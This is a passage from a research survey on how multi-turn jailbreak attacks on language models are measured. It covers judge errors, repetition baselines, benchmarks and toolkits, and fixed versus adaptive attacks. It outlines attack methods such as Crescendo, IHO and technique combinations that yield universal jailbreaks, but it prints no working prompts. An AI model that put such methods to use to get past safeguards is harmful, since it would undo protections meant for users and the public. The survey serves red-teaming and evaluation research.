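Tan and colleagues kept each attack's own stopping rule in their main comparison, which is reasonable when the question is which complete attack works best. PAIR stopped at a score of 10 from GPT-4o-mini, AutoDAN-Turbo at 8.5 from a Gemma-based judge, and JSB at 0.7 from Jev, so some of the difference between the attacks could come from these judges. Every laboratory that runs a reference attacker should use the same judge version and threshold.

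### False positives over a long search

Stopping at the first judged success also gives the judge many opportunities to be wrong. Let $f$ be the probability that it mistakes a failed reply for a success. If its errors are independent, they accumulate over $K$ failed replies in the same way as successes accumulate over repeated attempts:

$$P(\text{at least one false success}) = 1-(1-f)^K.$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $K = 50$, a judge that wrongly marks one failed reply in a hundred as a success would report success on $1-0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$ of goals even if the attack never worked.

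Real judges can have higher error rates. The best judge in Mu's tests had a false positive rate of 5.8% on replies that included refusals. The table shows the effect of that rate over a search, and how the results would change if a goal counted only after the judge found two successes.

| Error rate and rule | 5 replies | 10 replies | 30 replies | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, one success needed | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% |
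| 1%, two successes needed | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 5.8%, one success needed | 25.8% | 45.0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| 5.8%, two successes needed | 3.0% | 11.1% | 52.6% | 79.4% |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends something close to the second rule, collecting several replies that the judge accepts for each goal instead of stopping at the first. By the paper's count, an automated judge flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. Some of the flagged replies came from Best-of-N attacks with up to 10,000 tries per goal, which give a judge many chances to make a mistake.

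In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. A judge that misclassifies one reply to a goal will often misclassify the next, especially if the replies are similar, so requiring two successes helps less than the table suggests. It also misses goals where a long search finds only one real success.

False positives tend to make targets look more alike. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 60% against one model and 10% against another, and the judge scores $K = 50$ failed replies on each goal where the attack fails. If the judge wrongly marks each failed reply as a success with probability $f = 0.01$, the measured rates rise to about 76% and 46%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 30 because it is multiplied by $(1-f)^K$. The effect is probably smaller when most failures are plain refusals, which judges seldom misread, and should be largest for models that give long, evasive answers.

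### Separate judges for steering and scoring

If the in-loop judge also gives the final verdict, each of its false positives ends the attack and counts as a success. A second judge can catch some of these mistakes. In the 39.5% example, if an independent judge with the same 1% error rate read only the reply on which each attack stopped, both judges would be wrong on about 0.4% of goals. Real judges share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller, but the final judge would still have only one chance per goal to make a false positive. It loses this advantage if it reads every reply and counts the goal as a success when any of them passes.

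Scoring with a separate judge matters even more when the attack learns from its judge. GCG-REINFORCE, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, uses the judge's scores to improve its text, so it can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without getting more harmful answers. *Not All Turns Matter* used the HarmBench classifier for both the training reward and the main results, but checked for this problem by rescoring the attacks with GPT-4o and LlamaGuard 4. The attacker trained on two targets had an average success rate of 87.1% under the HarmBench classifier, 86.0% under LlamaGuard 4 and 77.7% under GPT-4o. Its lead over the best untrained multi-turn attack shrank from 49 percentage points under the classifier to 36 under GPT-4o. Some of the original lead may have come from fitting the judge, but most of it remained under GPT-4o.

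Using the same judge to guide an attack and to score it doesn't always raise the score. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B guided PAIR and was also one of the final judges. PAIR averaged 21% under Qwen3 and 46% under a separate classifier. The classifier may have been too lenient, and Qwen3's instructions for final judging may have been stricter than those it had during the attack.

A reference attacker's final judge should be a different model from its in-loop judge, but both should define success similarly. If the in-loop judge is much more lenient than the final judge, the attack will stop too soon, as JSB did at its lower thresholds. If it is much stricter, the attack will waste queries on goals it has already achieved.

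### Repetition as a matched baseline

The plain repetition baseline also has to match the attack's budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the same sampling settings for both and reporting the result of sending the request once alongside the baseline. Publishing the results for each goal then shows which goals needed no attack.

Their DeepInception experiment shows why this is necessary. The unmodified requests succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna with one response each. Five independent responses could raise that to as much as $1-0.76^5 = 75\%$, if all the goals were equally hard. The real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be close to DeepInception's 66%, in which case the nested stories would have added little. Rewriting with one search scored 16%, lower than sending the request once, although the difference is only four goals out of 50.

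The baseline for a multi-turn attack should have the same limit on target queries as the attack. If the attack can use 30, the baseline gets 30 fresh conversations with the same judges and stopping rule. Matching the number of queries the attack actually used would be unfair, because the attack stops early when it succeeds. A second baseline could repeat a good single-turn attack, which would test more directly whether the conversation itself helps.

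*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues for such a baseline. According to *Not All Turns Matter*, the paper claims that multi-turn attacks making the harmful request directly often do little better than repeated single-turn attempts, and that multi-turn evaluation can add judge errors. The first point may not apply to attacks such as Crescendo, which begin with harmless questions and use the target's answers, but the second applies to any long search.

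*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains one agent by reinforcement learning to jailbreak another, either in a single message with a larger token budget or over up to three turns. During training, success rates on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% for the single message and 77.4% for the conversation. In both cases the attacker settled on short prompts of about 70 tokens. The extra turns seem to have added little, but the single-message attacker was trained, so the result doesn't show what plain repetition would achieve.

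*Not All Turns Matter* reports results for one attempt and for three, which gives some idea of how much difference repeated attempts can make. The untrained attacker in this table is the small Qwen model that the researchers trained to produce their own attacker, and the goals are from HarmBench.

| Target | Untrained, 1 attempt | Untrained, 3 attempts | Trained, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
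| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1% | 40.9% | 79.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.6% | 42.1% | 84.1% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, two more attempts closed almost three quarters of the gap between the untrained and trained attackers, but on the other two targets they closed only about a third. Each attempt is a whole conversation, so this isn't a direct test of Yang, Lee and colleagues' argument. But it suggests that repeated attempts substitute for training much better on some targets than on others, and that a baseline measured on one model can't be used for the others.

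## Shared benchmarks and toolkits, and what each holds fixed

A laboratory that sets up a multi-turn attack from scratch has to choose an attacker model, its prompts and memory, a budget, a stopping rule and two judges. Several groups have published benchmarks or toolkits that fix some of these choices for all users.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

The first widely used standards, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both date from 2024. They fix which requests to test and how to judge the replies. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours and a trained classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems* that HarmBench's developers tested 33 models, always with a single prompt and a single reply. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, a defined threat model and a language model as judge. Anyone who submits an attack must also publish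 the prompts it produced.

Neither benchmark fixed the attacker. A benchmark for comparing attacks has to let the attacks differ, but this means two papers can use the same goals and still run very different attack programs. Ren and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used HarmBench goals, yet they report conflicting success rates for Crescendo against GPT-4o. HarmBench also has no way to track the resources an attack uses, according to a comparison of toolkits in *AdversariaLLM* (2025).

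### Rebuilding attacks from their papers

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out to standardise the attack code in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Their system turns a published paper into a module that runs in a common library. One language model reads the paper and writes a plan, copying the attack's prompts word for word. A second model writes the code, and a third checks it line by line against the plan and sends back corrections. The system then runs the module with the paper's goals, target, parameters and, where possible, judge, and compares the success rate with the published one. The process takes 28 minutes per attack on average.

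Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the papers alone. The rebuilt attacks scored an average of 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and mostly canceled out. A typical rebuilt attack differed from the original by about six points.

The system also sends an attack for further repair only if it falls more than ten points short of its published result, so overshoots remain. The six attacks repaired this way gained about nine points on average. Without the repair, the overall mean difference from published results would have been between one and two points below zero, which is still small. One overshoot is SATA-MLM, an attack that masks the harmful words in a request. It went from a published 68% to 88%, partly because the new module retries more reliably, which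 may make it a better attack but also means it is no longer the same attacker configuration.

Two attacks stayed more than ten points below their original results. SCP fell from 91.8% to 80.0%, and Fang and colleagues had only the paper to work from. ISA fell from 72% to 56%, even though they had its code. The repair step showed that ISA's logic already matched the original, so the gap probably comes from details such as the harness's message format and limit on reply length. Papers rarely report these details, and none of the five parts of Zhang and colleagues' scheme covers them.

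Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code, and the versions built with it scored about 20 points higher on average. The largest gap, 48.6 points, was for a multi-turn attack called GTA. A paper's description of an attack, even one detailed enough to pass peer review, may therefore be a poor basis for a reference attacker.

Only five of the 30 attacks are multi-turn, and they don't include Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker or X-Teaming. All five came within five points of their published rates, but four of those rates were 95% or higher. When rates are that high, a rebuilt attack with a much larger budget would score about the same, so the match is weak evidence that the configuration is right.

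Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks against ten targets with the same AdvBench goals and the same GPT-4o judge. They ran each attack with the parameters from its own paper, so the budgets differ. In slides for a conference talk, they describe selecting attacks under a budget as future work.

The unequal budgets affect how to read one of their main findings. Against GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies averaged 71.5%, while attacks that sample many independent prompts averaged 45.0%. Against GPT-5.1, the sampling attacks averaged 50.9% and the learning attacks 26.8%. Larger budgets could partly explain either lead, but the reversal is harder to explain that way because each attack had the same limits against both targets.

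The results also show that testing with a single attack can be misleading. The 30 attacks had an average success rate of only 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, and half of them never worked, but one called Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time. Someone who used one attack chosen at random as the standard would probably have concluded that the model was very robust.

### Recording settings instead of prescribing them

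*AdversariaLLM*, a toolkit from the Technical University of Munich, leaves most choices to the researcher and records them thoroughly. For every attack, it measures queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. It also reports the computation used to find an attack prompt separately from the computation used to sample replies to it. A single total would hide the fact that nearly all of GCG's computation goes into finding the prompt, while nearly all of Best-of-N's goes into sampling. The toolkit scores every step of an attack, so researchers can read off results for smaller budgets, and it saves the exact tokens given to the model.

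A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier studies. It warns researchers when a change, such as using a different model for a judge, means their setup no longer matches the published one. Researchers can ignore the warning, but they won't depart from the published setup by accident.

The toolkit's developers also measured how much the harness can affect results. Earlier code for GCG had tokenization errors, and correcting them raised the success rate by up to 28% with the same model, goals and algorithm. Generating replies to several prompts at once, which most programs do to save time, can also change the replies. With the standard code, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token reply in a batch as it gave alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% with the toolkit's own code. In a conversation, a small difference in an early reply can change every later message.

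*AdversariaLLM* includes two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker). The toolkit currently focuses on open-weight targets. Two laboratories could run its Crescendo with different attacker models and budgets and get results that aren't comparable, although their records would show why.

### Prompts prepared in advance

Three other projects do without a live attacker. They prepare their messages beforehand and send them to every target.

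*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* does this for single prompts. It applies 12 published attacks to 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, but reports results for only 11 attacks because the judge could not score the twelfth properly. Most attacks have several documented settings, so the team first tried these on about 15 other requests against three models and kept the settings with the highest success rate for each attack. No other candidate has such an explicit procedure for choosing a configuration. A multi-turn standard could copy it, preferably with more than 15 requests, because with so few the best of many settings may win by luck.

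The procedure also shows that tuning and testing can easily overlap. One of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, was later one of the eight targets, and one of the attacks had used the same model to write its prompts. The team discovered this after the tests but kept both the model and the attack, because they calculated that removing the attack could not change the model's grade. They warn that the result may overstate how much the attacks weakened the model.

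The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, which compares each target with and without the attacks:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of replies that don't violate the rules. Across the eight targets, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused because of the format, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. A success rate under attack alone would have hidden this, so a multi-turn benchmark should include the same baseline.

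As a reference attacker, the benchmark has two limitations. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and outside laboratories can't rerun the tests because MLCommons keeps the attacks private.

### A minimal standard and a price in dollars

The leaderboard from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, measures how cheaply someone could find a jailbreak that works on most requests in a dangerous field. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026 and proposed the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0.

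Under the standard, developers should deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" against a defined set of common jailbreak techniques and their combinations, so that no known or easily discovered instance "can reliably elicit operational compliance". The standard covers cybersecurity and weapons capable of mass casualties (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but in their view a model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use.

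The set contains 67 techniques. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 strengthen an attack (by giving the model a persona, for example), 17 disguise the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. Together they allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

They tested in three stages, separately for each model and each of five domains, because running every combination on every request would have required too many runs.

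1. Each combination is tried on eight requests and goes through if it works on at least half.
2. The survivors are tried on 24 new requests, again with a threshold of half.
3. The remaining combinations are tried on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that works on at least 75% of them counts as a universal jailbreak.

The early stages should lose few good jailbreaks, because a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

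Among the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one costs about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give only a minimum cost for those models. With no successes in 1,000 tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one combination in 330.

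The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. The red-teamer's 500 combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a skilled attacker would presumably pay much less. The prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

The judge probably makes the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. It consists of three automated scores, all from GPT-5.4-mini, and a reply counts as a success only if it passes all three. Compared with human labels, it wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. The correction for judge errors then gives the true success rate that corresponds to a measured 75%:

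$$\alpha = \frac{0.75-0.023}{0.764-0.023} \approx 0.98.$$

If these error rates hold for every combination, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to qualify. One that works on 90% would score about 69%, which is too low to qualify.

In biology, the judge missed about a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would be expected to score only about 67%. The threshold can still be reached, since ten of the red-teamer's combinations passed it in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3, presumably because the judge misses fewer successes when replies are very explicit. But finding no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology is weaker evidence of safety than the same finding would be in cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11% of real successes.

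The standard deliberately excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies, on the grounds that they take too many resources to run at this scale. Some tests are multi-turn because they include follow-up messages, but the wording of those messages is fixed in advance. Version 1.0 therefore excludes Crescendo, X-Teaming and the other interactive attacks, and a company could meet the standard without testing against any of them.

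### Multi-turn scripts

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three projects built around conversations. It provides 10,389 scripts of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful requests. The target writes its own replies, but they don't change the next message.

Song and colleagues began with about 2,200 multi-turn prompts from existing datasets and used them to train three open models to write new ones. They tested the new prompts on five targets with several judges and kept those that succeeded often. Another model rewrote prompts that worked on some targets but not others. The researchers then retrained the three models on the larger collection and repeated the process.

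Jain and colleagues' recorded attacks rarely transferred to new targets. Song and colleagues' scripts transfer better, probably because the team favoured scripts that worked on several models. The team's targets were also smaller and probably easier to attack.

The results depend heavily on the judge. These are the success rates with one trial per script.

| Target | Llama Guard as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
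|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 67.7% | 69.6% |

Llama Guard rates the DeepSeek model the most vulnerable of the five, while GPT-4o-mini rates it the least vulnerable. The two judges rank the targets in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.7 between the columns. Changing the judge mostly preserved the order of the targets in *MJ* and in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, but these results show that it doesn't always.

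The judge that agrees more often with human labels depends on the target model, so the labels don't settle which judge is right. On a sample of replies from the DeepSeek model, people agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge 13% of the time. On replies from Gemini, they agreed with Llama Guard 78% of the time and with the GPT judge 89% of the time. Every target received identical messages, so differences in the attack can't explain the disagreement between the judges.

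Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini also helped select the scripts, which gives MultiBreak an advantage over older datasets when the same two judges score the results. With two other judges, MultiBreak no longer had the highest success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, though it stayed well ahead on the DeepSeek model.

MultiBreak's success rate is also a share of scripts, with about four scripts for each harmful request, so it isn't comparable with the share of goals that most multi-turn studies report. Repeated trials change the rate a great deal. With ten per script, the DeepSeek model's rate under GPT-4o-mini rises from 26.6% to 77.9%.

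### One company's attacker on many models

Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, has run live multi-turn attacks on two groups of models. The first study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The attacks covered 96 harmful aims and used five strategies: Crescendo, splitting a request into parts, role-play, ambiguity, and rephrasing after a refusal. Conversations averaged five to ten turns, and the success rate ranged from 25.9% for Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.8% for Mistral Large-2.

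Chang and colleagues name their attacker model, which makes this one of the clearer descriptions of a commercial test, but they don't give its prompts, the maximum number of turns or the stopping rule. The number of trials is also unclear. They report 499 conversations across eight models, or about 62 per model. But one strategy alone had a success rate of 94.78% against Mistral Large-2, and a simple proportion needs at least 115 trials to round to that figure. The success rates must therefore be based on something other than those conversations.

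The multi-turn rates were 1.7 to 8.5 times the single-turn rates. Some of that difference may come from the requests, because the single-turn test used 1,024 prompts from a separate database. Some may also come from the extra target queries that a conversation allows.

The study also shows that a developer's own figures may reveal little about multi-turn attacks. OpenAI's model card for GPT-OSS-20B reports that the model refused 96.0% to 98.2% of jailbreak attempts, and Chang and colleagues describe their results as roughly consistent with this. Their single-turn success rate of 6.35% fits that description, but their multi-turn success rate was 39.7%.

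In May 2026, Conley and Chang reported on 15 closed models from five companies. They used the same five strategies and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, or about 466 per model. Success rates ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. The methodology section does not specify an attacker model, a turn limit or a judge, and treats how the attacks were labelled as outside its scope. Readers can't tell whether Cisco has replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a stronger attacker since the first study, so it isn't safe to compare the closed models with the open ones.

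Comparisons within the second study are more reliable because it tested every model with the same harness. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A result for Grok 4.1 Fast therefore means little unless researchers report the reasoning setting, even if they specify the attacker carefully.

Conley and Chang's results also broadly agree with those from a very different attacker, Zhang and colleagues' CrescendoX. Both attackers succeeded far more often against Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro than against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Conley and Chang reported success rates of 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 13% for each Claude model. Excluding Grok, the two attackers' success rates on the same model differ by up to 12 points. The agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants a rough ranking, though it covers only four models.

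Cisco recommends that developers publish multi-turn success rates for each strategy. It also recommends holding back a release if the success rate of certain single-turn attacks rises by more than three points, and reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. None of the three recommendations specifies an attacker. This omission matters most for the 15-point limit, because a stronger multi-turn attacker would push more models over it even if the models stayed the same.

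### What the candidates fix

The table shows which settings each candidate fixes for everyone who uses it. "Per attack" means each attack keeps its own setting, and "open" means the researcher chooses. The entries for the two Cisco studies come from their methodology sections.

| Candidate | Attacker model | Attack prompts | Budget | Stopping rule | Judge | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
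| HarmBench | Per attack | Per attack | Per attack | Per attack | Fixed | No |
| JailbreakBench | Per attack | Per attack | Per attack | Per attack | Fixed | No |
| Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues | Per attack | Per attack | Per attack | Per attack | Fixed | 5 of 30 attacks |
| *AdversariaLLM* | Open | Per attack | Open, but recorded | Open | Open, with warnings | 2 attacks |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | None at test time | Fixed, private | Fixed, one prompt | Fixed, one reply | Fixed | No |
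| AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues | None at test time | Fixed, partly private | Fixed, three stages | Fixed thresholds | Fixed | Scripted follow-ups only |
| MultiBreak, Song and colleagues | None at test time | Fixed | Script fixed, number of trials open | End of script | Open | Yes, scripted |
| Cisco 2025, Chang and colleagues | Fixed, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unstated | Average turns only | Unstated | Fixed, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes, live |
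| Cisco 2026, Conley and Chang | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Yes, live |

None of the candidates offers a complete configuration for live multi-turn attacks that independent groups could adopt. Those that fix the most settings have no live attacker, and those with a live attacker leave out settings that another laboratory would need. MT-JailBench comes closer, but it is a framework for comparing attacks and doesn't select one as the standard.

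Independent groups share only parts of their setups. Many use goals from HarmBench or AdvBench, and GPT-4o is a common judge. Crescendo comes closest to a common multi-turn method, since it appears in *AdversariaLLM*, MT-JailBench, Microsoft's PyRIT and Cisco's tests. But these are separate implementations, and Cisco's first study and MT-JailBench used different attacker models.

*AdversariaLLM* reported in 2025 that few researchers had adopted the existing attack frameworks and that new studies often used their own code. The paper expected judges to be easier to standardise than attacks, which seems right, because a judge needs only the request and the reply while an attacker has to work with the whole harness. The quickest way to standardise attacks is probably to take a public version of Crescendo and fix the rest of its configuration, starting with an open-weight attacker model and a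 limit on target queries.

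## Fixed attackers or the strongest available attack

If every laboratory ran the same version of Crescendo, with the same open-weight attacker model and the same limit on target queries, their success rates would be comparable. But each rate would measure only how vulnerable a target is to that one attacker, and real attackers can switch to whatever works best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) argues that researchers should test each defence with attacks that are adapted to it and given plenty of computing power. This comes closer to the worst case, but targets are no longer tested under the equal conditions that a reference attacker provides.

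### What a successful attack proves

An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the target's worst-case vulnerability, provided the judge labeled the successes correctly. If an attack succeeds on 30% of goals, the target is vulnerable on at least that 30%, and a better attack might succeed on many more.

Let $w_i$ be the worst-case rate for target $i$, meaning the share of goals on which the best attack that the threat model allows would succeed. The reference attacker falls short of this by some amount $g_i$. Apart from chance and judge errors, it measures

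$$m_i = w_i - g_i.$$

For two targets, A and B, the measured difference is

$$m_A - m_B = (w_A - w_B) - (g_A - g_B).$$

If A is really more vulnerable, the reference attacker ranks the two targets correctly only when $w_A - w_B$ is larger than $g_A - g_B$. A weak attacker can still rank targets correctly, because an equal shortfall on both cancels out. The ranking fails when the attacker suits one target much better than the other, as in this invented example.

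| Target | Worst-case rate | Shortfall | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 points | 30% |
| B | 60% | 15 points | 45% |

A is 20 points more vulnerable than B, but the attacker understates A's vulnerability by 35 points more than it understates B's, so A looks 15 points safer. Testing more goals would make researchers more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

Nobody can observe the worst-case rate directly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes how robustness researchers try to bound such a quantity from above and below. Attacks supply the lower bound, and certificates supply the upper one by proving that no permitted input can do more than a given amount of damage. To prove that model A is more vulnerable than model B, a researcher would need a lower bound for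 A that exceeds an upper bound for B. But most certification methods don't scale even to large image datasets, and language models are a much harder case. Without a certificate, the upper bound for B is 100%. Any ranking of language models by worst-case vulnerability, whether from fixed or adaptive attacks, therefore rests on an assumption about how far each model's measured rate falls below its worst-case rate.

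Three defences for Llama-3-8B may be a real example of a reversed ranking. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, compared an earlier trained attacker, Jailbreak-R1, with their own method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). In IHO, a language model writes many prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training then makes the model favour the kinds of prompt that scored best. The cycle repeats several times, separately for each target. Both attacks send single prompts and can draw 512 replies per goal. The success rates on 40 goals that IHO had not trained on were:

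| Defence | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 17% | 72% |
| Latent Adversarial Training | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous Adversarial Training | 45% | 53% |

Circuit Breakers looks like the most robust defence under Jailbreak-R1 and the least robust under IHO. If the judge is right, Jailbreak-R1 fell short by at least 22 goals on Circuit Breakers, while its known shortfall on each of the other two defences is three goals. With 40 goals, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±20 percentage points. Under IHO, the 27-point gap between Circuit Breakers and Latent Adversarial Training is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 19-point gap between Circuit Breakers and Continuous Adversarial Training could be.

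The judge is a bigger worry, because the same judge was used to train IHO and to score it. When one of the researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, the estimated success rate fell most for Circuit Breakers. Replies from the other two defences weren't labelled, so the reversal might disappear after correction. However, there is independent evidence that Circuit Breakers is highly vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues attacked it using reinforcement learning, checked the successes by hand, and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench goals.

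### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who defend image classifiers met this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. Designers tested their published defences with their own attacks, and other researchers then broke most of those defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for such tests, including a check that an attack does better with a larger budget. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used new adaptive attacks to break many defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves.

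Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that guidelines were not enough, because no existing attack worked reliably without tuning for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user and runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly alters the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a limit. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random changes and uses only the classifier's outputs.

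Croce and Hein show one way a shortfall can arise without any difference in vulnerability. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged. But the gradient that PGD follows can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack then makes no progress. They found a published defence in which the gradient was rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better, so in the terms used above, $g$ shrank while $w$ stayed the same.

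Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower. The designers had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak, and a fixed attack that wasn't tailored to any particular defence was enough to show this. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to be the minimum test for any new defence and didn't present it as the strongest possible attack.

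*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations and AutoAttack as the standard test. Two features of the leaderboard help keep the shortfall small. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation process that runs at test time, because these can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. It also has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy found with any attack. For the top three entries on the main leaderboard at the time, the two columns differed by at most 0.06 percentage points.

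Language models can't easily meet these entry conditions. Most chat systems sample their replies at random, and many have filters that give an attacker no gradient to follow. In image research, an attacker with no limit on its changes can always succeed by replacing the whole picture, so if it fails, the test must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that language model researchers lack this check, because automated attacks often fail even on undefended models. A low success rate may therefore mean either a strong target or a poor attack.

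Even for image classifiers, a fixed attack hasn't produced a stable ranking. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the permitted size of changes to an image, which RobustBench holds at one value. Under one way of measuring size, 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 dataset moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under another, all ten models on the larger ImageNet dataset moved by at least two. This size limit is roughly analogous to the query budget in a conversation, so a multi-turn standard with a single budget would probably have the same weakness.

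### Equal conditions and unequal effort

Multi-turn research needs the comparability that AutoAttack brought to image classification. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies use different goals, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. Single-prompt studies have begun to equalise some of these conditions. For example, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attack techniques the same access to the target and the same number of queries, and keeps those budgets when it compares defences.

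Adaptive attacks are hard to apply equally to different models because they depend on the people who design them. If a team spends two weeks attacking one model and an afternoon attacking another, the second will probably look safer. Adaptive attacks can also fall short of the strongest possible attack, by an amount that varies with the team's effort and skill, which are harder to record than a query limit. Another team may not be able to reproduce the result, and would have to redesign the attack for next year's models. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

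Outside researchers may not be allowed to look for the strongest attack. OpenAI suspended the account that Limbach and colleagues used for preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for red-teaming access. They chose not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons, and tested GLM-5.3-Flash instead. A developer could examine a published reference attacker with a known budget and approve it in advance, which would be harder with an attack that changes as the researchers learn.

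### Defences that hold only against known attacks

The strongest evidence against relying on a fixed attack comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an automated search that keeps and varies the best prompts, or human attackers. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

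Two of the defences mark or repeat the user's instructions so that the model is less likely to follow instructions hidden in other text. Standard attack prompts succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks. Training on known attacks seems to have taught these systems to resist little besides those attacks. A developer who trained a model on conversations from a public reference attacker could get the same misleadingly good result.

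A live attacker is harder to train against than a fixed list of prompts, because it can change its wording when the target refuses. But its prompts could still follow a recognisable pattern, particularly if the same attacker model always uses the same template.

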